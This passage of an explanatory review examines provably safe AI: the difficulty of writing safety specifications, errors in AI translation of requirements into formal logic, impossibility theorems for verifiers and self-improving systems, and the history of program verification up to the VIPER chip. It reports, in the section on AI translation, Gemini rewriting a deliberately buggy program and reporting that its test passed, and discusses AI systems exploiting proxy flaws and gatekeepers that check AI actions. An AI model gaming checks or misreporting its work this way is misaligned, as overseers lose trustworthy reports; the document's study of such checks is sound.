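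Omohundro proposes verifying the database instead, which turns the harmlessness problem into the task of ensuring that the database handles every possible request correctly. This simplifies the problem, but it works only for things that people can redesign, and nobody can rebuild a human body or an ecosystem to a specification.

Safety is hard to specify for the biology laboratory that Hatfield-Dodds raises as an example in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*. The specification must allow Kevin Esvelt's research, which includes genetically altering wild populations and preventing engineered pandemics. A ban on dangerous pathogens would stop much vaccine research. A rule that no pathogen may leave the building would still let a scientist publish instructions for making one. A rule against any work that raises the expected number of deaths is closer to what people want, but applying it would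 require predicting what every reader of every paper will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with harmful advice. They consider forbidding an AI from giving advice it believes is harmful, which would avoid the need to predict the advice's effects. But a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, and nobody has one for a black-box model. They also suggest proxies, measurable stand-ins for a vague idea. For automated medical research, for example, the specification could limit the potency of any disease-causing molecule the system produces.

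An AI that optimises hard for a proxy may find cases where the proxy doesn't match the real aim. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An AI that must make a molecule's toxicity score as low as possible can always gain by exploiting another flaw in the score. If it only has to keep the score below 5, it gains nothing by lowering it further. This gives the AI less incentive to exploit flaws, but a molecule with a score of 4 can still be dangerous if the score measures the wrong thing.

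### Software that nobody has specified

Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that even most ordinary software has no coherent specification. He thinks an emergency effort could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, for about $2 billion or less, because computer scientists know what a compiler should do and have already verified another one. But he argues that no budget would guarantee a verified web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is.

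The PDF format has proved hard to specify precisely, even though it seems an easier case than safety, with a well-maintained standard and billions of devices that can open it. People blame the software when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format, but could not classify most files in a large collection as either good or bad. Its final specification neither described what real PDF readers do nor settled what they ought to do.

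Clients of Galois, a formal verification company, usually have too many partial specifications, such as a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois finds that a system does something its documents rule out, the client often replies that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that feature six months ago. When Mike Dodds of Galois asks whether a new specification should allow some behaviour, clients typically answer that nobody has thought about it.

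This is a strong argument against expecting complete specifications for most software, but a safety property can be much narrower. Dodds's own example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler rules out memory errors in programs that nobody has otherwise specified. This works because programmers agree on what memory errors are and can define them without describing the outside world, neither of which is true of harm.

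### The advocates' replies

Ammann's main reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that nobody has to formalise human values. Engineers can take on the far less ambitious task of specifying the job a particular system should do and, separately, the states it must never enter. The verifier then has to show that the system reaches its goal while avoiding the forbidden states. For the water tank, the goal would be to supply customers and the forbidden state would be an overflow. Including the goal rules out the useless solution of never adding water.

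A list of forbidden states rules out only the harms that somebody thought to include. For example, an AI assigned to keep a water tank at a set level could drain a river to do it and still satisfy the specification. In a narrow setting, engineers can find most such omissions and limit what the AI controls. This becomes harder with a more general AI, because they have to consider more of the things it could do.

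Even a narrow property can be hard to define. One project on the *Provably Safe AI* list is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Commenters asked whether picking would include using an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, or a robot arm that takes the real key from its owner's pocket. Omohundro replied that a security claim always concerns a stated class of attackers, and that the strictest class is any agent that obeys the laws of physics. He would design the lock so that the part an attacker can reach contains no information about the correct key. This would defeat the electronic key without requiring a list of possible tools. But the robot arm also obeys the laws of physics, so the specification still has to exclude stolen keys.

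Ammann also argues that a gatekeeper can check recoverability instead of a complete definition of safety. This makes the proof easier, but a state is recoverable only if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on, so someone still has to define "safe". The reply therefore helps most where safety was already easy to define, as with the tank.

Her third suggestion is to have narrow AI systems look for surprising implications of a specification and cases it gets wrong. The best evidence for this comes from TiCoder, a tool Lahiri describes. It generates several programs from one request, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. If the request is for the items two lists share, the user might have to decide whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering no rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15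 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

TiCoder works because people can often recognise a right answer even if they can't state the rule. They are less likely to recognise one in a biology laboratory, where experts may disagree about an experiment whose effects will take years to appear. Language models also miss many bugs in ordinary software. In a test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, the conditions they wrote caught one in eight. Those were older models, and they caught some bugs that an established tool had missed, but finding some bugs does not show that none are left.

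The remaining reply is that different people can inspect an explicit specification, whereas nobody can read a model's trained-in values. If a formal specification omits a danger, a critic can point to the line that should have covered it. Ammann contrasts such specifications with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, because it is unclear how those principles affect the model's behaviour. Dantas and colleagues add that two of the 58 principles in such a constitution may conflict, and that nobody can prove that the model obeys any of them.

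This advantage shrinks as the specification grows. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can oversee very long AI-written proofs by checking only the statement at the end, and gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line although its proof takes hundreds of pages. But a safety theorem about a nuclear reactor's controller might have to describe the program, the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 essay also known as *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, warns that reviewing such a statement may be as hard as reviewing the code. Engineers can leave some details of the system unspecified and write a proof that holds for any version of them, but many useful guarantees depend on those details.

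In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one advocate accepted much of the critics' case, writing that very capable general-purpose chatbots probably cannot be safe until researchers have learned how to align AI with human values. But the advocate argued that enormous economic growth would not require such chatbots, because people could agree on a separate specification for each narrow use. If so, the approach needs many modest specifications instead of one for general AI, and its success depends largely on how easily people can produce them.

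### How well AI translates requirements

Autoformalization could make specifications cheaper. Its most common errors are hard to notice because the result is valid formal language. Suppose a company requires an agent to identify a customer before changing a booking, and an AI translates the rule incorrectly:

```
Intended:    no booking changes until the agent has identified the customer
Translated:  after every change, the agent eventually identifies the customer
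```

An agent that changes the booking first and asks for identification later satisfies the translated rule. A verifier could prove that the agent always satisfies this rule, and the company would wrongly believe its customers were protected.

Well-formed translations often have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates a description of a planning problem into PDDL, a formal planning language. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed but only 24.8% were correct, and the best specially trained model got 34.2% right. In temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order of events, leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time. But no study in the survey reports a rate of wrong meanings below 10% for open-ended tasks.

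These figures are partly out of date, since GPT-4o was released in 2024. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on translating mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted more translations as well formed than an AI judge rated faithful, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points depending on the system. The gap was largest for the researchers' own agent, with 87.2% well formed and 57.7% rated faithful. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 points of that gap to real translation errors. The other 5.7 points were faithful translations that the AI judge had wrongly rejected, so the agent's true success rate was about 63%.

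The two newest models did much better. The judge, GPT-5.2, was older than both and rejected 54 of their translations, but a review found real translation errors in only 4 of them, so the judge was the limiting factor. Translation may soon stop being a serious obstacle for mathematics. Safety requirements will probably remain harder to translate, because a requirement like "do not harm the patient" doesn't start out precise the way a mathematical statement does.

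The same experiments show a danger in letting an AI revise its translations until Lean accepts them. Lean's feedback made translations better formed and more faithful, but nearly half of the additional translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. *Sage* (2026) lists errors that Lean's compiler cannot detect, including missing conditions, empty placeholders, and statements that reveal the answer to the problem. Checking that a statement is true is not enough either, because a true statement can still be the wrong translation, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out.

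Newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether a translation preserves meaning. *MathAtlas* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if it is both well formed and faithful. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) uses hidden theorems to test the translation in both logical directions, which can expose statements that are too weak or too strong. Such tests depend on somebody already knowing what the correct statement implies, and a company formalising a new safety rule has no such reference to check against.

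An AI can also change the thing it is supposed to verify. The January essay describes giving an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asking it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported that it passed. Engineers can guard against this by running the original program and its formal model on the same inputs and comparing the results. The essay still describes finding out and checking what people want as a main bottleneck, even though its authors work on AI-written proofs.

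### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Few useful systems can have zero risk, so many specifications need a numerical limit, such as the highest acceptable chance of a blackout in a year. Engineers can estimate what a given limit would cost, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

One option in Ammann's 2026 programme plan is to limit how much risk an AI adds compared with doing nothing. Suppose an electrical grid has a 2% chance of a major blackout each year without AI. A specification that capped the risk at 1% would rule out even leaving the grid alone. A relative limit might let the AI add up to 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 2.1%. But ten systems that each added this much could together add a full percentage point, so somebody also has to limit their combined risk. An AI could also keep the total risk within the limit while moving risk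 from one town to another.

Ammann's programme seeks ways for the people affected to deliberate over these choices, and mathematical bargaining solutions for combining their preferences. The best-known bargaining solution, published by John Nash in 1950, picks the option with the largest product of each side's gains over having no agreement. Suppose an AI will manage a reservoir. A looser risk limit lets it store more water for farmers but gives people downstream less protection from floods:

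| Risk limit | Farmers' gain | Downstream residents' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Adding up the gains favours the loose limit, which leaves the residents with almost nothing, whereas Nash's rule favours the moderate one. Nash's rule also doesn't require a common unit for the two groups' gains, because doubling all the farmers' numbers would double every product and leave the order unchanged. But both groups have to report their gains honestly, and the rule doesn't count people outside the negotiation, such as future residents. Ammann acknowledges that information about people's preferences will often be incomplete, and wants methods that can handle this.

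Omohundro proposes to formalise voting methods and prove that future infrastructure carries them out correctly. One such method is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so people can express strong preferences but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. A commenter with a background in cryptography objected that proving this is much weaker than proving that society is safe, for example from AI-designed bioweapons, and added that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas. Omohundro replied that this was only the initial stage, and that people could not fully trust more advanced social contracts without provably secure hardware and software to carry them out.

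## What the impossibility theorems show

Once people have agreed on a specification, someone still has to prove that a program meets it. Mathematicians have known since 1953 that no general procedure can decide this for every program. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use results of this kind to draw conclusions about AI, and some of these conclusions are much stronger than the papers' theorems support.

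### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as never deleting customer records, rather than properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever stops. Suppose somebody had an algorithm, called halts, that always got this right. They could then write this program:

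```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        run forever
    else:
        stop
```

If `halts` returns "yes", the program runs forever, and if it returns "no", the program stops. The answer is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

Now suppose somebody had an algorithm that could always tell whether a program will ever delete the records. To find out whether some program M stops, they could apply the algorithm to this:

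```
def trap():
    run M in isolation     # M cannot touch the records
    delete the records
```

This program deletes the records if and only if M stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

The difficulty can arise in very short programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

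### The price of the standard reply

The standard reply is that engineers can write programs that are easy to verify and refuse to run the rest, so they don't need to verify every program. An AI has verified a compression library despite Rice's theorem, and the Linux operating system already has a verifier that admits extensions to its kernel only if it can prove them safe. However, a verifier that never approves a dangerous program has to refuse some safe ones.

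Pérez-Acle's paper examines that price for a gatekeeper that reads an AI's programs before they run. A "rulebook" here is a finite set of rules under which every approval, or every refusal, comes with a certificate that a checker can confirm in finite time. The paper asks whether such rulebooks could cover three requirements completely:

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
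|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A certificate can establish only what a finite record can prove. If a program is forbidden to open a safe, a record of it opening the safe proves that it broke the rule, but a record of a million steps in which the safe stays shut doesn't show what the program will do next. Some programs have a short proof that they never open the safe, but no formal proof system contains such a proof for every program that never does.

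Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook misses:

```
search for a certificate that this program is safe
if the search finds one:
    open the safe
```

If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified a dangerous program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, the program's search never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. Adding a rule to cover this program creates a new rulebook, but there is then another program that the new rulebook cannot certify.

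A time limit removes the impossibility, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation for the whole period and see what it does. But for some programs, any gatekeeper that is always right must take about as long as that test run, so one that reads code quickly must sometimes make mistakes or refuse to decide.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how many useful programs a gatekeeper would refuse. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the number can be small. For the rule about the safe, methods that never approve wrongly reached a verdict on 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. In 2.2 million longer random programs, every violation that Pérez-Acle could identify happened within 128 steps. Crude methods can refuse far more. In another experiment, approving only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere admitted 71.9%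 of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Random programs are a poor guide to what an adversarial AI would submit, although an adversary gains little from submitting a safe program that the gatekeeper refuses.

The definitions also leave out most of the difficulty discussed in the previous section, since the forbidden operation is a single known instruction and nobody has to define harm. But they demand more than a gatekeeper needs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. For example, a company could require the gatekeeper to admit programs written from approved templates and make admitting any others optional.

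### Whether every safe system has a proof

Omohundro argues the opposite, that every safety property that holds must have a proof. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if something is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms.

The axioms of arithmetic have many models. One consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but others also contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Suppose a program never opens the safe at any ordinary step. The statement "there is a step at which the program opens the safe" might still be true in one of the other models, because of one of the extra numbers. In that case, the program never opens the safe in reality, but the statement that it never does is not true in every model, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof.

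Pérez-Acle's omitted program shows that a safe program can lack a safety proof. Suppose the rulebook consists of all valid safety proofs from some sound set of axioms. The omitted program is then one that searches for a proof of its own safety. It is safe, but its safety cannot be proved from those axioms. Omohundro's claim is therefore false as stated, and so is the inference in his paper with Tegmark that a system without a proof must have a flaw.

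Adding an axiom that the original axioms are sound makes a proof possible, but the new set has its own unprovable case. A better defence is that real machines are finite. A machine with m bits of memory, running without outside input, has at most 2^m states, so after that many steps it has either opened the safe or started repeating itself. Every true statement about whether such a machine opens the safe therefore has a proof, if only by listing the steps. But with just 1,000 bits of memory, the list could have about 10^301 entries.

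Omohundro also argues that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, and this doesn't depend on Gödel. Engineers who design a system to be safe usually have a reason for thinking it is, and they can often turn that reason into a proof. This supports designing systems for verification, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can find a proof for a system built without one in mind.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

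Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that an AI system can have at most two of three properties. An earlier version of the paper used "safe" where this one has "accurate", and "AGI" where it has "human-level reasoning". The new words fit the definitions better:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
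- People trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts. Let A be the AI, and let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A answers that G stops, and otherwise stops. If A is accurate, it cannot answer that G stops, because G would then loop forever. So G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer, so A does not reason at human level. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to detecting programs that enter predefined harmful states, and to systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers.

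The theorem is correct, but its definition of human level is extremely demanding. An AI that surpassed every scientist would not meet it, because of one puzzle designed to make that AI fail. People would fail a similar test, but that would not show that they reason below human level. For example, Alice cannot correctly assert the sentence "Alice will never correctly assert this sentence". The sentence is therefore true, and her colleagues can correctly assert it.

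The proof that G stops also assumes, without proving it, that A is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the proof may be wrong too. The theorem limits safety verification only slightly, because a trusted verifier has to answer "don't know" about some programs, and a gatekeeper can refuse to run them. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

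### Complexity and provability

Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above some level of complexity. It builds on Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which argues that no checker can verify every truth.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, whereas a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Hasan encodes the AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x. The theorem states that, for large enough n, a sound proof system cannot prove any statement of this form:

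```
x complies with the policy   AND   the complexity of x is greater than n
```

If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement and then print x. That program would show that x has low complexity, which contradicts the statement.

Hasan's conclusion that the system cannot certify compliance for all complex cases does not follow. The second half of the statement, that the case is highly complex, is unprovable by itself, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, and a safety verifier does not need to prove it. Suppose a policy requires a car to brake whenever an obstacle is less than 50 metres away. The input is a sensor log with a million random digits, followed by a distance of 30 metres, and the output is "brake". The string is very complex, but a verifier only has to read the distance and the output to prove compliance. Hasan's conclusion is false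 for every policy that a computer can check directly, probably including many of the stopping-distance rules he gives as examples.

Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output as a remedy. If the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof in the system, so the remedy would fail for them too. Attaching proofs is still a sensible design, but this theorem doesn't justify it.

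### Systems that modify themselves

Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program that rewrites itself, whether the next version will be safe. A system could still reject any change that lacks a safety proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares that approach with a classifier, which estimates from a change's measurable features whether it is safe.

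At step n, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a dangerous change and tₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

```
δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ...  to stay finite    (limited risk)
t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + ...  to grow forever   (unlimited improvement)
```

If safe and dangerous changes can have the same features, a classifier can lower δ only by lowering t as well. Scrivens proves that such a classifier cannot meet both conditions if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. It might meet both under certain slower schedules, but improvement would still be very slow.

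Suppose a classifier scores each change, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than dangerous ones. To accept only one in a million dangerous changes, it needs a threshold so high that only about 87 in a million safe changes pass. A gate that uses sound proofs has δ = 0 at every step, so it avoids this trade-off. Scrivens estimates that it would accept about 500,000 changes in a million steps, assuming it can prove half of the safe changes safe.

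The simplest such gate uses a safety margin. Suppose a robot stays at least 6 centimetres from an obstacle, and engineers have proved that changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most 3 centimetres. Any change smaller than 2 units is then safe. Scrivens tried this kind of gate on GPT-2, a small language model, adjusting 147,456 numbers. The gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes, but its guarantee relied on estimated bounds on the effect of a change. With proved bounds, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 numbers.

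This impossibility result favours proof over statistical screening, but only under generous assumptions about the proof-based gate. If the share of useful changes that the gate can prove safe keeps falling as the system becomes more complicated, the system's total improvement may also stop growing. The theorem about classifiers doesn't show how to define a dangerous change or prove that a large change is safe.

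### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that designs its own successor needs a reason to trust that later versions will keep its goals, a further problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in a system of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor with the same rule. It cannot examine each of the successor's future actions, because it is not smart enough to predict them, so it tries a general argument:

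1. The successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI cannot prove the second step in T. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. If T could prove that implication for every S, it would prove every S, including 0 = 1, and would be useless. So the AI cannot approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

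One way around this is to give the successor weaker axioms. The first AI can use T plus an axiom that T is sound, which lets it trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor can trust only an AI with even weaker axioms, so an AI that starts with ten extra axioms of this kind runs out after ten generations.

Another response is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. Even an agent that preserves its goals is safe only if those goals were good to begin with.

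The most practical way is to prove what the successor does, without relying on a general claim that its proofs are true. Adam Chlipala's *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes starting with compilers, which translate programs into a form a machine can run. A verified compiler comes with a proof that every program it translates behaves the same after translation. Since the compiler is itself a program, the proof also covers the compiler translating itself. By induction, the new version and each one after it are correct. The CakeML compiler already achieves verified self-compilation.

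Chlipala wants researchers to extend this to a compiler that searches for better versions of itself, using many processors at once. Compilers are an unusually easy case because "behaves the same" is a precise requirement. Even so, the proof may miss a leak of information. In one of Chlipala's examples, the specification lets an email server list an employee's messages in any order. A server that ordered them according to the contents of the boss's inbox would meet the specification but reveal a secret. The proposed solution is to specify a set of safe behaviours, each fixed in advance, and let the system choose one.

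A gatekeeper also avoids the obstacle. If every successor can act only through the same checker and cannot replace it, the AI does not have to prove its successor trustworthy. The people who installed the checker still have to accept that its axioms are consistent, which is one of Kang and Kim's four conditions, but Löb's theorem does not stop them from accepting this on grounds other than a proof from those axioms.

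### What remains possible

The theorems show that no test can take the code of any AI and always correctly report whether it is safe. They also show that no fixed set of checkable rules can approve every safe program and no dangerous one. Finally, an AI cannot justify trusting its successors by using its own axioms to prove that everything those axioms prove is true.

These theorems do not rule out the gatekeeper for the water tank, which checks a proposed inflow with one line of arithmetic and always finishes. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, which runs only code that comes with a proof, also remains possible because it can reject any code without one. The same is true of a self-improving system that keeps its current version until a fixed checker accepts a proof about the next one. Such a system could miss many good improvements because nobody can prove them safe, and the theorems do not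 show how often that would happen.

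## The program verification controversy of the 1970s to 1990s

Impossibility theorems about verifiers don't establish how much verification can achieve in practice. Computer scientists argued about that question for about twenty years in relation to ordinary programs and chips, and much of the dispute about AI repeats their arguments.

### The hope of proving instead of testing

Alan Turing, in 1949, and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct. According to McCarthy (1989) in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Robert Floyd generalized their method in 1967. In this method, the programmer attaches statements to points in a program and proves that each one is true whenever the program reaches that point. Tony Hoare turned the method into a set of logical rules in 1969, and Edsger Dijkstra later developed programs and their proofs together.

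W. D. Maurer of George Washington University gave a good example in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to Communications of the ACM. In modern notation, this program sorts n numbers:

```
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] <= a[i+1]:
        i = i + 1
    else:
        swap a[i] and a[i+1]
        if i > 1: i = i - 1
        else:     i = i + 1
```

At the start of each pass through the loop, the first i numbers are in order. This is trivially true when i is 1. If the next number is no smaller than the i-th, the first i + 1 are in order, and i goes up. Otherwise the program swaps the two numbers, which leaves the first i − 1 in order, and i goes down. If i is 1, the swap puts the first two in order, so i goes up instead. When i reaches n, the whole list is in order.

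But i moves both up and down, and a colleague of Maurer's could not prove that it ever reaches n. Maurer's solution was to count U, the number of pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The quantity 2U − i + (n − 1) is never negative when the loop begins, and it falls on every pass. For the list 3, 1, 2:

| List | i | U | 2U − i + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
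| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero, so the program stops.

In 1969 Hoare called programming "an exact science" because, in principle, people could work out everything a program does from its text. He hoped for this kind of knowledge about every program. In *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978), McCarthy called it "a continuing disgrace" that programmers still debugged their programs. He wanted computers to check proofs of correctness and, as far as possible, to find them.

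### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that this hope rested on a false picture of mathematics. A written proof only begins to give mathematicians confidence in a theorem. Their confidence grows as its discoverer explains it to colleagues, referees examine it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work, which gives mistakes many chances to surface. Even so, a false proof of the four-colour theorem survived for eleven years. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists proved contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered its proof only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

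They argued that proofs about programs cannot go through this process because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. The programmer could only accept the proof on blind faith, so they concluded that verification was "bound to fail" to give anyone confidence.

Several of their other objections do not depend on readers. They argued that the step from people's informal wishes to a formal program must itself be informal. Specifications of working systems change constantly and are enormous; the payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing one line can wreck a program, and they saw no reason to think that a proof about the old version would help with the new one. They also feared that designers who believed in a proof would remove other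 safeguards, making any failure a disaster like the sinking of the Titanic. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because verified programs should not contain errors.

Dijkstra's *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* responded to an earlier version of the paper, from a 1977 conference, and called it "very ugly". He accepted that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but he denied that proofs about programs have to be long. He said that finding a short argument is the mathematician's job, and that researchers were already exchanging elegant proofs about programs. Maurer described a similar exchange. He was about a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting all the pairs, and he rushed back to tell his colleague.

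De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer was excited because the program was compact and interesting. They doubted that he would feel the same about a report writer in an accounting system. This is also a fair answer to Dijkstra, since his defence works only for programs with short proofs.

Maurer had a better argument, which does not depend on anyone reading the proofs. He pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler, and that they could learn to trust a verifier in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro now make essentially the same argument for trusting a small checker.

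The 1979 authors also asked for objective evidence that verification was as effective as even casual testing, since they knew only of testimonials from verifiers. Another correspondent, Richard Hill, doubted that coding errors were the main problem. He cited a survey of 69 organisations that spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement, but only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours, on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Much more went on changes that users wanted, which no proof against the original specification would have prevented.

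Leslie Lamport defended verification in his *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he wrote that the paper it answered made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He mainly objected that the paper contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with the most naive supporters of verification, although he admitted that there were quite a few such supporters.

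### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract structure, from a program, which makes a physical machine do something. Mathematicians can prove facts about algorithms. But a machine's behavior depends on its materials and surroundings, which people know only from experience, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do.

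Ten researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer's article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a parody, since nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such claims. One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, later did work on accidents that critics of provable safety now cite.

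The most useful replies dealt with the size of the gap between mathematical models and physical machines. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that denying any useful link between the two would make physical science impossible. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepted Fetzer's point but saw it as a limit on all applied mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a model and need separate evidence that the model fits. That evidence is unusually good for computers because people designed them.

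Barwise, a logician, was much less confident about modelling the people and places around the computer. He wrote that many bugs come from situations designers never anticipated, and that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires. Ammann and Dickson have been arguing about the same gap between a model and the thing it represents, and Fetzer's logic cannot be used to determine how large that gap is for an electrical grid or a human cell.

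Even Hoare's 1969 claim was ambiguous. Barwise had quoted it without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either a computer's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Hoare's claim is reasonable if the word refers to the model, but impossible if it refers to the real surroundings.

### The VIPER microprocessor

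While this argument went on, a British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), was trying to produce a verified chip called VIPER, a simple 32-bit microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It had no interrupts and stopped if it detected an error. RSRE described it at four levels, from what each instruction should do down to the circuit of logic gates. A complete proof would have linked each level to the next.

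Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the upper proofs with HOL, a program that builds and checks formal proofs. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, audited the whole chain for NASA:

| Link | Evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to major steps | Cohn's machine-checked proof, with over a million inferences | Any connection to the lower levels |
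| Instructions to functional blocks | Cohn's formal account of what the blocks do for each instruction | Proof that the results match the specification |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | Proof that the patterns cover every case |

The first proof took six months but showed little about the chip's arithmetic. Both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover how that unit worked. Cohn did find mistakes in the description of the major steps. For example, the description checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one just fetched, an error that an earlier hand proof had missed. The chips did not have this fault because RSRE had written the description for the proof and the manufacturer did not use it.

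The second link was left incomplete because there was too little time and basic theorems about strings of bits were missing. For an addition, one level computed a 34-bit sum and the other a 33-bit sum, and both then kept the last 32 bits. An engineer can see that the results agree, but nobody had proved it, and other cases were less obvious.

For the third link, RSRE marked some inputs as "unknown" so that one simulation could stand for many. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test covers both possibilities. This can amount to a proof if the tests cover every case, but RSRE never showed that they did. It also tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for how the slices fit together.

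Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They did not think formally verifying a processor was impossible. Hunt's own processor, the FM8502, had proofs in a single logic from the gates up. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to their report that Fetzer was right about physical devices.

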